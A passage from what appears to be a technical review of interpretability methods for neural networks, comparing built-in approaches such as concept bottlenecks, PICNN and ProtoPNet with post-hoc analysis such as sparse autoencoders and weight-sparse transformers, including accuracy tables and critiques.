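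$$L_{\text{multi}} = -\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{p,q\in\mathbf{I}_c} z^{(p)}\cdot z^{(q)}}{\sum_{p\in\mathbf{I}_c,\,q\in\mathbf{I}} z^{(p)}\cdot z^{(q)}}$$

This loss is low when images of the same category activate the same groups and images of different categories activate different groups. A group that activates for cats should then stay inactive for horses.

The compositional CNN usually lost less accuracy than the interpretable CNN, but it did worse at telling six animals apart.

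| Network and task | Ordinary | Interpretable CNN | Compositional CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, single VOC animals | 98.66% | 95.39% | 97.12% |
| ResNet-18, single VOC animals | 97.77% | 93.30% | 96.90% |
| DenseNet-121, single VOC animals | 98.29% | 96.55% | 97.52% |
| VGG-16, birds | 99.86% | 96.51% | 99.27% |
| VGG-16, six VOC animals | 89.71% | 91.60% | 87.51% |

Shen and colleagues also compared the filters' inconsistency with that of a baseline meant to be meaningless, made by shuffling an ordinary CNN's feature maps among the images. The ordinary CNNs scored close to this baseline. However, the baseline is not completely random, because the animals fill their cropped photographs and a map moved from one photograph to another can still land on the torso. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with network dissection, in which ordinary filters matched concepts far more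 often than random mixtures of those filters did.

The inconsistency score also counts the background as a concept, so a filter that fires only on grass gets a perfect score. This is reasonable for a method meant to find regions, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether the network found animal parts.

The group loss doesn't stop filters from switching between parts. If all the filters in a group fire for faces in some photographs and for tails in others, their maps are perfectly correlated and the loss is as low as if they fired only for faces. Shen and colleagues intended each filter to cover nearly a whole part, but the loss would be just as low for a group whose filters all respond to the same half of a head. Someone must also choose the number of groups, and on portraits, 16 groups picked out more detailed patterns than eight.

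Like the interpretable CNN, the method runs short of filters when there are many categories, so Shen and colleagues tested multi-category networks only on the six animals.

### Filters reserved for classes

A class-specific filter responds to images of one class or a few similar classes. Earlier researchers assigned filters to classes by hand before training. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lets the network learn the assignment.

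They store it in a matrix $G$, called a class-specific gate. The entry $G_{ck}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly filter $k$ belongs to class $c$. During training, an image can take one of two paths. On the ordinary path, the classifier receives the last layer's feature maps unchanged. On the gated path, the network first multiplies each map by the entry for the image's correct class. If the image shows a cat, filters with an entry of 0 in the cat row contribute nothing. The whole loss is

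$$L = \text{CE}(y,\hat y) + \lambda_1\,\text{CE}(y,\hat y^{G}) + \lambda_2\,d(\|G\|_1,\,g)$$

where CE is the usual classification loss, $\hat y$ and $\hat y^{G}$ are the predictions of the two paths, and $d$ penalises the gate if its entries add up to more than a limit $g$. The largest entry for every filter must be 1, so the network cannot satisfy the penalty by closing a filter to all classes. To get a good prediction from the gated path, the network has to concentrate the evidence for a class in the few filters that stay open for it.

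The gated path blocks most filters, so its gradients are weak, and training on both paths at once worked poorly. Liang and colleagues therefore alternated between the two, using the gated path for one pass in three on CIFAR-10. The finished network uses only the ordinary path.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.92% with the gate and 91.69% without it. The entries of the trained gate averaged 0.1000, the lowest value the constraint allows with ten classes, so nearly every filter belonged to a single class. In 20 similar networks that Liang and colleagues examined, each class typically had about six of the 64 filters to itself, and the classes shared about four.

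They also tested the effect of removing filters, which Zhang and colleagues did not report for the interpretable CNN. When they removed the filters whose gate entry for "plane" was above 0.5, the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network still recognised planes after they removed the 10% of its filters that fired most strongly for that class. This is direct evidence that the decision depended on the reserved filters and that no others could replace them.

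Another experiment used single filters to locate animals in photographs. For cats, the average intersection-over-union score was 0.47 with the gate and 0.38 without it. This comparison is less reliable because the two networks also differed in learning rate and number of frozen layers.

A class-specific filter can still be entangled. For example, a filter that fires for both the head and the legs of a cat would pass every test of class-specificity, since both parts belong to cats. Shen and colleagues similarly object that class-specific filters do not represent parts or regions. Someone who already knows that the network answered "cat" learns little from seeing that a cat filter fired.

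### PICNN

Guo and colleagues kept the two paths but replaced the continuous gate with random on-off switches. Their method, PICNN, learns a probability $p_{y,i}$ that filter $i$ belongs to class $y$. For each training image, it draws a switch $z_i$ that is 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise, and sets the map to zero if the switch is 0. One classifier receives the complete maps and then the switched ones, and the total loss is

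$$L = L_{\text{dis}} + \lambda L_{\text{int}}$$

where $L_{\text{dis}}$ is the classification loss for the complete maps, $L_{\text{int}}$ is the loss for the switched maps, and $\lambda$ is 2.

A random draw has no gradient, so training could not ordinarily adjust the probabilities. Guo and colleagues solve this by writing the switch as $z_i = p_{y,i} + \eta_i$. If the probability is 0.7 and the draw turns the filter on, $\eta_i$ is 0.3. The gradient calculation treats $\eta_i$ as a constant, so a small increase in the probability counts as an equal increase in the switch.

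The design can also leak the correct label. If that label selects the row of probabilities, the pattern of zeroed maps reveals it, and the classifier can predict the label from the pattern without using the image. In their experiments, $L_{\text{int}}$ quickly fell to zero for this reason, so they replaced the correct label with one drawn at random from the first path's prediction. If the first path gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%, the cat row is used 70% of the time. The class-specific gate can leak the label in the same way, since the correct label selects its row, but its ordinary path doesn't receive this information.

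Guo and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18. They measured accuracy with all the filters, with only the filters in one class's cluster, and with all the filters except those. The last column shows a score that Liang and colleagues introduced, which is the most information a filter's activation gives about any one class, averaged over the filters.

| Network | All filters | Only the class's filters | All other filters | Information score |
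|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 58.8% | 95.0% | 0.191 |
| Compositional CNN | 95.5% | not applicable | not applicable | 0.067 |
| Class-specific gate | 83.0% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 0.132 |
| PICNN | 95.1% | 94.8% | 33.3% | 0.243 |

Guo and colleagues' result for the class-specific gate contradicts the original study. Liang and colleagues reported no loss of accuracy and a rise in the information score from 0.112 to 0.160, while Guo and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 12 percentage points and the filters carried less information about the class than ordinary filters did. The two studies used different networks, and Guo and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so poorly suited settings could explain some of the gap. No independent group took part in either comparison.

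PICNN's 94.8% accuracy with only the class's filters is weaker evidence than it looks. The random label keeps the correct answer out of the second path's input, but the pattern of switched-off maps can still reveal the first path's prediction, and repeating that prediction would give nearly the same accuracy. The drop to 33.3% without the class's filters is better evidence that the network depends on them. This result still needs a fairer baseline, because Guo and colleagues assigned the ordinary network's filters to classes at random. Removing the filters that activate most for a class, as Liang and colleagues did, would be a harder comparison.

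The separation was also much weaker on the six VOC animals. Without the class's filters, accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 63.9% for ResNet-18 and from 94.0% to 87.3% for EfficientNet-B0. In DenseNet-121, the other filters recognised the class more accurately with PICNN (76.3%) than in the ordinary network (71.4%). Guo and colleagues suggest that DenseNet's connections from early layers bring too many low-level features into the last layer.

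PICNN reduced accuracy more when there were more classes. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 61.9% to 55.5% on TinyImageNet, which has 200. At the standard setting of 12.8 filters per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 12,800 filters. The method added at most 5% to the computing time. It also worked on a transformer, whose CIFAR-10 accuracy went from 79.9% to 80.2%.

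### Axes aligned with named concepts

A filter assigned to a class has no name more specific than that class, whereas concept whitening gives features names chosen by a person. Bau and colleagues had shown, by rotating AlexNet's features, that a rotation can change what single features mean without losing any information. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) used this fact, choosing the rotation that gives selected features the desired meanings.

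Their module replaces one batch normalization layer and has two steps. Whitening subtracts the average from the features $\mathbf{Z}$ and transforms them so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated:

$$\psi(\mathbf{Z}) = \mathbf{W}(\mathbf{Z}-\mu\mathbf{1}^{\top}), \qquad \mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{W}=\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average and $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Whitened features stay whitened under any rotation, which leaves the second step free to choose a rotation $\mathbf{Q}$. For each concept $c_j$, the designer supplies $n_j$ example images, and the module looks for the axes $\mathbf{q}_j$ on which those examples have the highest average values:

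$$\max_{\mathbf{q}_1,\ldots,\mathbf{q}_k}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n_j}\,\mathbf{q}_j^{\top}\psi(\mathbf{Z}_{c_j})\mathbf{1}\qquad\text{with}\quad \mathbf{Q}^{\top}\mathbf{Q}=\mathbf{I}$$

In two dimensions, for instance, the average whitened airplane image might lie at (0.6, 0.8). Rotating this point to (1, 0) makes the first coordinate measure "airplane". Training adjusts the rest of the network for its ordinary task and updates the rotation after every 20 batches of images.

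The example images can come from a separate dataset, so the main training set needs no concept labels. Chen, Bei and Rudin trained on scene photographs from Places365 and cropped examples of objects such as beds and people from MS COCO. They started from trained networks and needed only one more pass through the data. With three concepts in each run, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 53.9% for ResNet-18 and rose from 54.7% to 54.9% for ResNet-50.

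They also measured how well the features separated seven concepts. The cosine similarity between images of different concepts averaged about 0.74 in an ordinary network and 0.05 with concept whitening. Rotating a space doesn't change its angles, so this comparison mainly tests the whitening step and is a weak test of whether the axes match their names. The evidence that they match comes from the images with the highest values on each axis, which all showed the intended concept when the module replaced layer 16.

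In layer 2, the highest-scoring images for "airplane" generally showed a white or grey object against blue, and those for "bed" had warm colours. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on the airplane axis than on the bed axis. Chen, Bei and Rudin regard these colour patterns as discoveries about how the network approximates a concept early on. The patterns also show that naming an axis after a concept doesn't give it that meaning when the layers below it cannot recognise the concept.

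Whitening also creates a problem for parts and wholes. Wherever there is an ear, there is also a head, so accurate detectors for the two would be correlated. Whitened axes are uncorrelated, so at least one of the two would have to deviate from its concept. The axes without an assigned concept remain as hard to interpret as before, and they are the great majority when a layer has hundreds of features and only three are assigned concepts.

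### Concept bottlenecks

Concept whitening leaves unnamed features available to the classifier. A concept bottleneck model is meant to remove them. It first predicts a list of named concepts from the image and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made an ordinary network into such a model by giving one layer exactly one unit per concept. If $g$ predicts the concepts and $f$ predicts the label from them, the joint version minimises

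$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

The first term measures label errors and the second measures concept errors. In the sequential version, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions. In the independent version, $f$ learns from the true concept values and takes $g$'s predictions as input only after training.

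All three versions need concept labels for the training images. Koh and colleagues trained networks to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical measurements, such as the width of the joint space, for each of about 36,000 x-rays. They also trained networks to distinguish 200 bird species in the CUB200-2011 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Error on bird species |
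|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where radiologists already use those ten measurements to decide the grade. On the birds, the joint version recovered most of the accuracy the other two lost, because it could adjust its concepts to help predict the label.

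Because the label depends on the concept units, a person can change a unit and see how the label changes. On the x-rays, replacing two predicted concepts with their true values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with $\lambda$ set to 0.01, inserting the true values slightly increased the error. The units in that model no longer represented the concepts they were named after, and the label predictor had learned to use the other information they encoded.

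Koh and colleagues labelled every bird of a species with the same attributes, chosen by majority vote, whether or not each attribute was visible in the photograph. A network can therefore get the wing colour right by recognising the species from its beak, and the concept accuracy does not show when this happens.

### Leakage through concept scores

A concept unit usually outputs a probability or an unbounded score, and such a number can carry more information than the concept's name suggests. Suppose two bird species both have red wings. If the "red wing" unit outputs 0.90 for one and 0.99 for the other, both predictions are correct, and the label predictor can still tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) credits Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) with showing that such soft scores make it possible. For concept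 $i$, task leakage occurs when

$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

that is, when the predicted concept has more mutual information with the label than the true concept has.

The leaked information can be unrelated to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that encodes the name of a basketball team in its "young" unit to predict "male". Such leakage does not lower accuracy and can raise it, so the usual tests do not reveal it. Leakage could account for some of the joint model's advantage on the bird photographs, but Koh and colleagues did not measure it.

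Several recent measures are designed to detect leakage. One compares two simple classifiers that predict the label, one from the true concepts and the other from the predicted concepts. If the second does better, the predicted concepts contain information about the label that the true ones don't. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two scores based on information theory, one for extra information about the label and one for extra information about other concepts. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested another measure, mainly on synthetic data, and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

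*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds of score for four designs, each from a single training run.

| Design | Extra information about the label | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck model | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

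A concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector instead of one number, which, as in X-Caps, leaves more room for leakage. The energy-based model seems almost free of leakage, but only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore shows that the concept predictions contain little leakage, but doesn't show whether the model uses them to predict the label.

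One remedy is to round each prediction to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it, so both red-winged species would produce the same value, 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an improvised limit on information. A unit could still leak some information by switching on for the wrong birds in a pattern that helps the label predictor, but this would lower its concept accuracy.

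If the concepts are not enough to determine the label, removing leakage also removes information needed to predict it. Some designers add a second route from the image to the label. This can restore accuracy, but it makes the effect of changing a concept by hand less predictable, because the second route may carry information about the same concept.

### Comparison with stored examples

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a prototype network that classifies a photograph by comparing pieces of it with pieces of training photographs. It might label a bird a cardinal because the bird's head resembles that of a particular cardinal in the training set. Training requires only image-level labels, with no list of concepts.

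At each position in the last feature maps, the activations of all the filters form a vector, which describes one patch of the image. ProtoPNet stores a number of learned vectors of the same kind, called prototypes. For prototype $p_j$, it finds the closest patch:

$$d_j(x)=\min_{z\in\text{patches}(x)}\|z-p_j\|^2$$

The closer an image patch's vector is to a prototype, the higher the similarity score, and the last layer adds up the scores with a separate set of weights for each class. To show what a prototype means, the method finds the training image patch whose vector is nearest to it, as *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes.

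Chen, Li and colleagues report that a ProtoPNet's accuracy is comparable to that of the same network without prototypes, and that combining several ProtoPNets brings it close to some of the best networks. The explanation is part of the calculation, since each class score is a weighted sum of the similarities to the prototypes.

The network's similarity scores may not match what a person would call similar. The scores depend on the distance between vectors, and nothing in the design ensures that two patches with nearby vectors look alike. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, reports that noise and JPEG compression can corrupt the scores. Compression often leaves a photograph looking the same to a person, and if the score still changes, the network was comparing something the person cannot see.

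Even when two patches look alike, the pair does not show which shared feature led the network to match them. Two bird heads, for example, may share a colour, a beak shape and a blurred green background. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* adds a separate method for explaining the learned prototypes, although the design was meant to be interpretable without one. The highlighted patch can also be misleading about which part of the image the network used, because the receptive field of a high layer extends well beyond the patch.

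Shen and colleagues point out that ProtoPNet constrains whole feature vectors rather than single filters. Rotating the features and prototypes together leaves every distance between them unchanged, so comparing them does not favor filters with one meaning during training. AlexNet's task loss did not favor such filters either, for much the same reason.

The table lists what the designer must provide for each method and how the method affects accuracy. The accuracies come from different datasets and networks, so only the two figures within a pair are comparable.

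| Method | Constraint | Labels beyond the image's class | Where it acts | Accuracy, ordinary → constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional CNN | Filters in a group fire in the same places | None | One high convolutional layer | 98.66% → 97.12% (VGG-16, single VOC animals) |
| Class-specific gate | Each filter serves one or a few classes | None | Last convolutional layer | 91.69% → 91.92% (CIFAR-10); 95.2% → 83.0% when Guo and colleagues repeated it |
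| PICNN | A class's filters suffice to recognise it | None | Usually the last convolutional layer | 95.2% → 95.1% (CIFAR-10); 61.9% → 55.5% (TinyImageNet) |
| Concept whitening | Chosen axes match named concepts | Example images of each concept | Any layer with batch normalization | 54.5% → 53.9% (ResNet-18, Places365) |
| Concept bottleneck model | The label depends on named concepts | Concept values for the training images | One layer before the label predictor | 82.5% → 80.1% (joint version, birds) |
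| ProtoPNet | The label depends on similarity to stored patches | None | A layer after the last feature maps | "Comparable", according to its designers |

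## What does building features in offer that post-hoc analysis does not?

Capsules, filter losses and concept bottlenecks all require training the network differently, and several of them reduce its accuracy, while post-hoc analysis does neither. The main argument for building interpretability in anyway is that an explanation made after training can misdescribe the network, whereas a constraint imposed during training can be part of the calculation that produces the answer.

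### When an explanation differs from the model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop ProtoPNet and concept whitening, makes the strongest form of this argument. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she defines an explanation as a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the first model's behaviour. If it reproduced all of it, nobody would need the first model, so the two must disagree somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user may not know when.

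A post-hoc explanation can also match a model's predictions while relying on different features. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the datasets she has worked with, so an explanation based on race could closely match the model's predictions even though the model never uses race. Similarly, an explanation based on a cat's whiskers could match the predictions of a network that relies on the ears, because most photographs of cats show both.

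Another weakness of heat maps is that they show which part of an image the network uses but not how the network uses it. Rudin shows two heat maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Researchers often show only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

Rudin recommends models whose explanations are their actual calculations, such as ProtoPNet. Its explanation, a weighted sum of similarities, describes its last step exactly. However, the explanation is guaranteed to match the calculation only in the step that the designer constrained. An ordinary CNN still calculates the vectors that ProtoPNet compares.

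The guarantee is weaker for the interpretable CNN. Its filter loss affects the weights only during training, and the mask is the only added component that remains in the finished network. Whether a "head" filter responds only to heads therefore depends on how training turned out, as it does for a filter in an ordinary CNN.

Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her evidence is strongest for tabular data whose columns already have a clear meaning. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, and being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data. Her theoretical argument is that a limited dataset often allows many different models to be about equally accurate, and a large enough set of them probably includes an interpretable one.

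Training may not find an accurate interpretable model even when one exists, and Rudin acknowledges that the search can take more computation and expertise. The results for images are mixed. In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) report that their prototype network detected drusen, a type of deposit, in retinal scans about as well as the best uninterpretable models. By contrast, the interpretable CNN lost accuracy on photographs of single animals.

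### What post-hoc analysis can find

Post-hoc analysis works on networks that already exist, including ones too expensive to retrain. It doesn't change the weights, so accuracy stays the same, and researchers can apply a better method later without replacing the network.

Post-hoc analysis can also find features that nobody thought to specify. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 had no name until researchers found them, so they couldn't have been on a designer's list of concepts. Unexpected features can also be faults. Rudin describes developers who noticed that their x-ray network was using the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of x-ray machine. A list of clinical concepts probably wouldn't include that word, but in a concept bottleneck the same information could still reach the label predictor by leaking through the scores of other concepts.

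Rudin uses the x-ray case to argue for interpretable models, but she adds that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the fault. Her main objection, that an explanation can differ from the network it explains, applies only to post-hoc methods that build a second model to imitate the network's predictions. Researchers who silence a filter and measure the change in the "cat" score are experimenting on the network itself, so they avoid this problem, though they can still misread the result.

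### Explaining a capsule network

Designers who build features in still need post-hoc methods to name filters and interpret capsule dimensions. Some researchers hoped that routing would make this extra work unnecessary for capsule networks. In an ordinary network, layer-wise relevance propagation explains a prediction by dividing its score among the neurons of each layer in turn, working backward to the pixels. *Improved Explainability of Capsule Networks* (Shahroudnejad, Mohammadi and Plataniotis, 2018) argues that a capsule network already produces a similar relevance path when it classifies an image. To trace the path, one starts at the winning class capsule, selects the lower capsules with large coupling coefficients to it, and repeats the process in the layer below if that layer also uses routing.

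Suppose a capsule network rejects an image of a face whose parts are in the wrong places. The part capsules with long output vectors would show a reader which parts the network found, and their disagreeing votes on the pose of the whole face would show why it rejected the image.

The argument assumes that routing drives the coupling coefficients of irrelevant capsules toward zero, which three cycles do not guarantee. Couplings alone also leave out the size of the votes. To include it, one can split the length of the class capsule's total input $s_j$ among the lower capsules:

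$$\|s_j\| = \sum_i r_{ij}, \qquad r_{ij} = c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i}\cdot\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}$$

The contribution $r_{ij}$ is large when capsule $i$ has a strong coupling and a long vote in the direction of the total, and negative when the vote points the other way. The contributions add up exactly, but they do not predict what would happen if a capsule were missing, because the network would recalculate the other coupling coefficients.

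In experiments on handwritten digits, Shahroudnejad and colleagues gave each class capsule two numbers instead of 16. When they varied these numbers, stroke thickness and shape changed together. They also found that in all but one of the errors among 1,000 test images, the correct digit had the second-longest capsule, so that capsule can be a useful warning. Neither result depends on the coupling coefficients, so these experiments did not test the path.

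A test of the path would have to intervene in the network, one image at a time:

1. Silence the capsules on the path and measure how much the class capsule shortens.
2. Silence the same number of randomly chosen capsules with similar activity, and compare the two effects.
3. Silence everything except the path and check whether the network still gives the same answer.
4. Calculate the path for a different class, and check that it selects different capsules.

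The last step guards against the problem with the husky and the flute. The silencing experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues lacks the second step. If routes hardly change between images, as Mitterreiter and colleagues found for CapsNet, even a path that passes the first three steps may explain little about a particular image.

In *Investigation of Capsule Networks Regarding their Potential of Explainability and Image Rankings*, Quetscher, Kaufmann and Frochte trained a CapsNet on handwritten letters. For each image, they used the decoder to reconstruct two letters, one from the capsule for the correct class and one from the capsule for the strongest alternative. An incomplete "b", for example, might produce both a recognisable b and h, showing the reader the two ways the network could classify it.

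They also compared the length of the correct capsule with how closely its decoded picture resembled the original. The correlation ranged from 0.53 for the letter I to 0.91 for V. The network associated I and L more often than any other pair. In 622 of the 800 test images of I, the L capsule was the strongest alternative.

Quetscher and colleagues see an advantage over post-hoc methods because the class score and the decoder's picture come from the same capsule values. But the decoder is a separate network, which they trained for 20 more passes through the data after finishing the rest of the CapsNet. It also smooths over breaks in strokes and adds missing strokes, so some of what it draws is not in the image. The correlation with vector length is unsurprising, since a short vector gives the decoder numbers close to zero, and the drawings from such vectors were faint. The pictures are useful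 for comparing possible readings of a letter, but they don't show which strokes determined the score.

### Learning a dictionary from a trained network

Sparse autoencoders try to separate entangled features without retraining the network. They start from the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so each feature corresponds to a direction across several neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns a dictionary of such directions. If $x$ is a vector of activations from the trained network, the autoencoder calculates

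$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Each number in $z$ gives the strength of one dictionary feature, and the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. The function $\sigma$ is ReLU in the basic version, and $b$ is a learned offset. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ accurate while keeping most of $z$ at or near zero:

$$L = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k |z_k|$$

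For example, suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the dictionary has three directions: "cat face" at (1, 0), "car" at (0.6, 0.8) and "grass" at (0, 1). The activation (0.6, 0.8) could come from a car with strength 1, or from a cat face with strength 0.6 and grass with strength 0.8. Both reconstructions are exact, but the sparsity penalty is 1 for the car and 1.4 for the cat face and grass, so the autoencoder identifies a car. If the photograph shows a cat on grass, this explanation is wrong. Sparsity is an assumption about how the network stores information, and a low loss doesn't prove it.

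*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes three common faults. In feature splitting, the autoencoder divides one concept among several features, such as "stripes" and "belly" for a striped belly. In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding to cases that a specialised one covers, so a "bird" feature might not respond to cardinals. In feature composition, concepts that often occur together merge into one feature.

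Sparse autoencoders, a post-hoc method, have produced favourable results on vision models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable features in several kinds of model, including the image encoder DINOv2, and uses autoencoder features to steer the images a diffusion model generates. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, to recognise aircraft and then applied the method to its last stage. Several features matched recognisable aircraft structures, but others were entangled, and the features located parts only coarsely.

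Klotz and colleagues compared dictionary features with human labels for photographs of birds and everyday scenes. The features came from the activations of DINOv2 and CLIP, a model that links images with text. For each labelled attribute, they looked for up to three features that together switched on in the images with that attribute. They then edited photographs to change one attribute at a time, such as making a bird's plain belly striped, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as expected.

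Trained autoencoders did clearly better than untrained ones on both tests, but they matched the attributes much less well than simple classifiers that Klotz and colleagues trained on the same activations using the labels. The network therefore contained the information, but the autoencoders failed to isolate much of it.

A larger dictionary did not always help. With TopK, a common design, features matched the bird attributes better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but their response to edited photographs peaked early and then fell sharply. Some features in the larger dictionaries had apparently detected something that tended to appear with an attribute, rather than the attribute itself. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

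In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tried to measure interpretability without labelled attributes. They gave a language model captions of image patches, along with the strength of one dictionary feature in each patch, and asked it to name the concept. They then asked it to use that name to predict the feature's strength in other images. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. They also calculated a monosemanticity score, which is higher when the images that activate a feature resemble one another.

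The table shows their results for three autoencoder designs, averaged over nine combinations of image encoder and dataset. Lower density means fewer features are active, and a reconstruction score of 1 is perfect.

| Design | Density | Reconstruction | Autointerpretability | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.008 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

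All three designs reconstructed the activations well but scored low for interpretability. Matching pursuit had the best average on one of the two interpretability scores and the worst on the other. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind is enough.

The low scores do not all count equally against the autoencoders. Klotz and colleagues found that the monosemanticity score hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, so it is a poor basis for judging either. The basic design was also not very sparse. The autointerpretability score can be low even for a clear feature if the captions omit a visual detail. To check this score, Chiaburu and colleagues asked 16 people to do the language model's task for two features, "branches" and "water". Over 14 images, the people's scores and the model's correlated at 0.62, but with so few images the true value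 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a further doubt, using measures developed for language models. It compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some of the weights are random and frozen. When a classifier could use the five most helpful features for a concept, the frozen versions did only 3% to 8% worse. A dictionary can therefore do well on such tests even when training has shaped only part of it. This does not contradict Klotz and colleagues, whose baseline had learned nothing.

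### Training a network to have few connections

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for sparse activations in a finished network, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built sparsity into the weights during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many other neurons, which should reduce entanglement.

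They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text in code with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, a set of connected units that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. At equal performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance. A routing path in a capsule network would need to pass the same two tests, one that keeps only the path and one that removes it.

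The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues saw that a long list would dilute the average and predicted that the model would then close too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new error is stronger evidence for an explanation than finding a plausible name for a neuron.

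Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. With the total number of parameters fixed, greater sparsity made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger improved both circuit size and capability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some units were still entangled, especially in circuits for harder tasks. The team also had to interpret the circuits after training. They studied three tasks by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each circuit took a researcher about a day.

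*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have an interpretable role, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues have also begun to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing network, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark, though a second example worked less well. The sparse model is built to be interpretable, but here it serves as a post-hoc explanation, so Rudin's question about whether a second model matches the first applies to it too. All of these experiments used text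 or code, so they don't show whether an image network with so few connections would have clearer features.

### How the two approaches compare in practice

The differences between particular methods are often larger than the difference between the two approaches.

| | Built-in interpretability | Post-hoc analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Exact for a step that the architecture constrains, such as ProtoPNet's weighted sum. A loss gives no such guarantee. | A substitute model can be wrong. Silencing units tests the network itself. |
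| Labels | Class labels for the filter loss, concept values for concept bottlenecks | None to train a sparse autoencoder, marked images for network dissection |
| Accuracy | From a slight gain to a loss of several percentage points | Unchanged |
| Computation | At most 5% more for PICNN, 100 to 1,000 times more for weight-sparse transformers | No retraining, but a sparse autoencoder needs training of its own |
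| Coverage | Usually one or two layers, or the concepts on a list | Any layer, but the method may miss features |
| Scale | Mostly small images or few classes, and some methods run short of filters | Already in use on large models such as CLIP |

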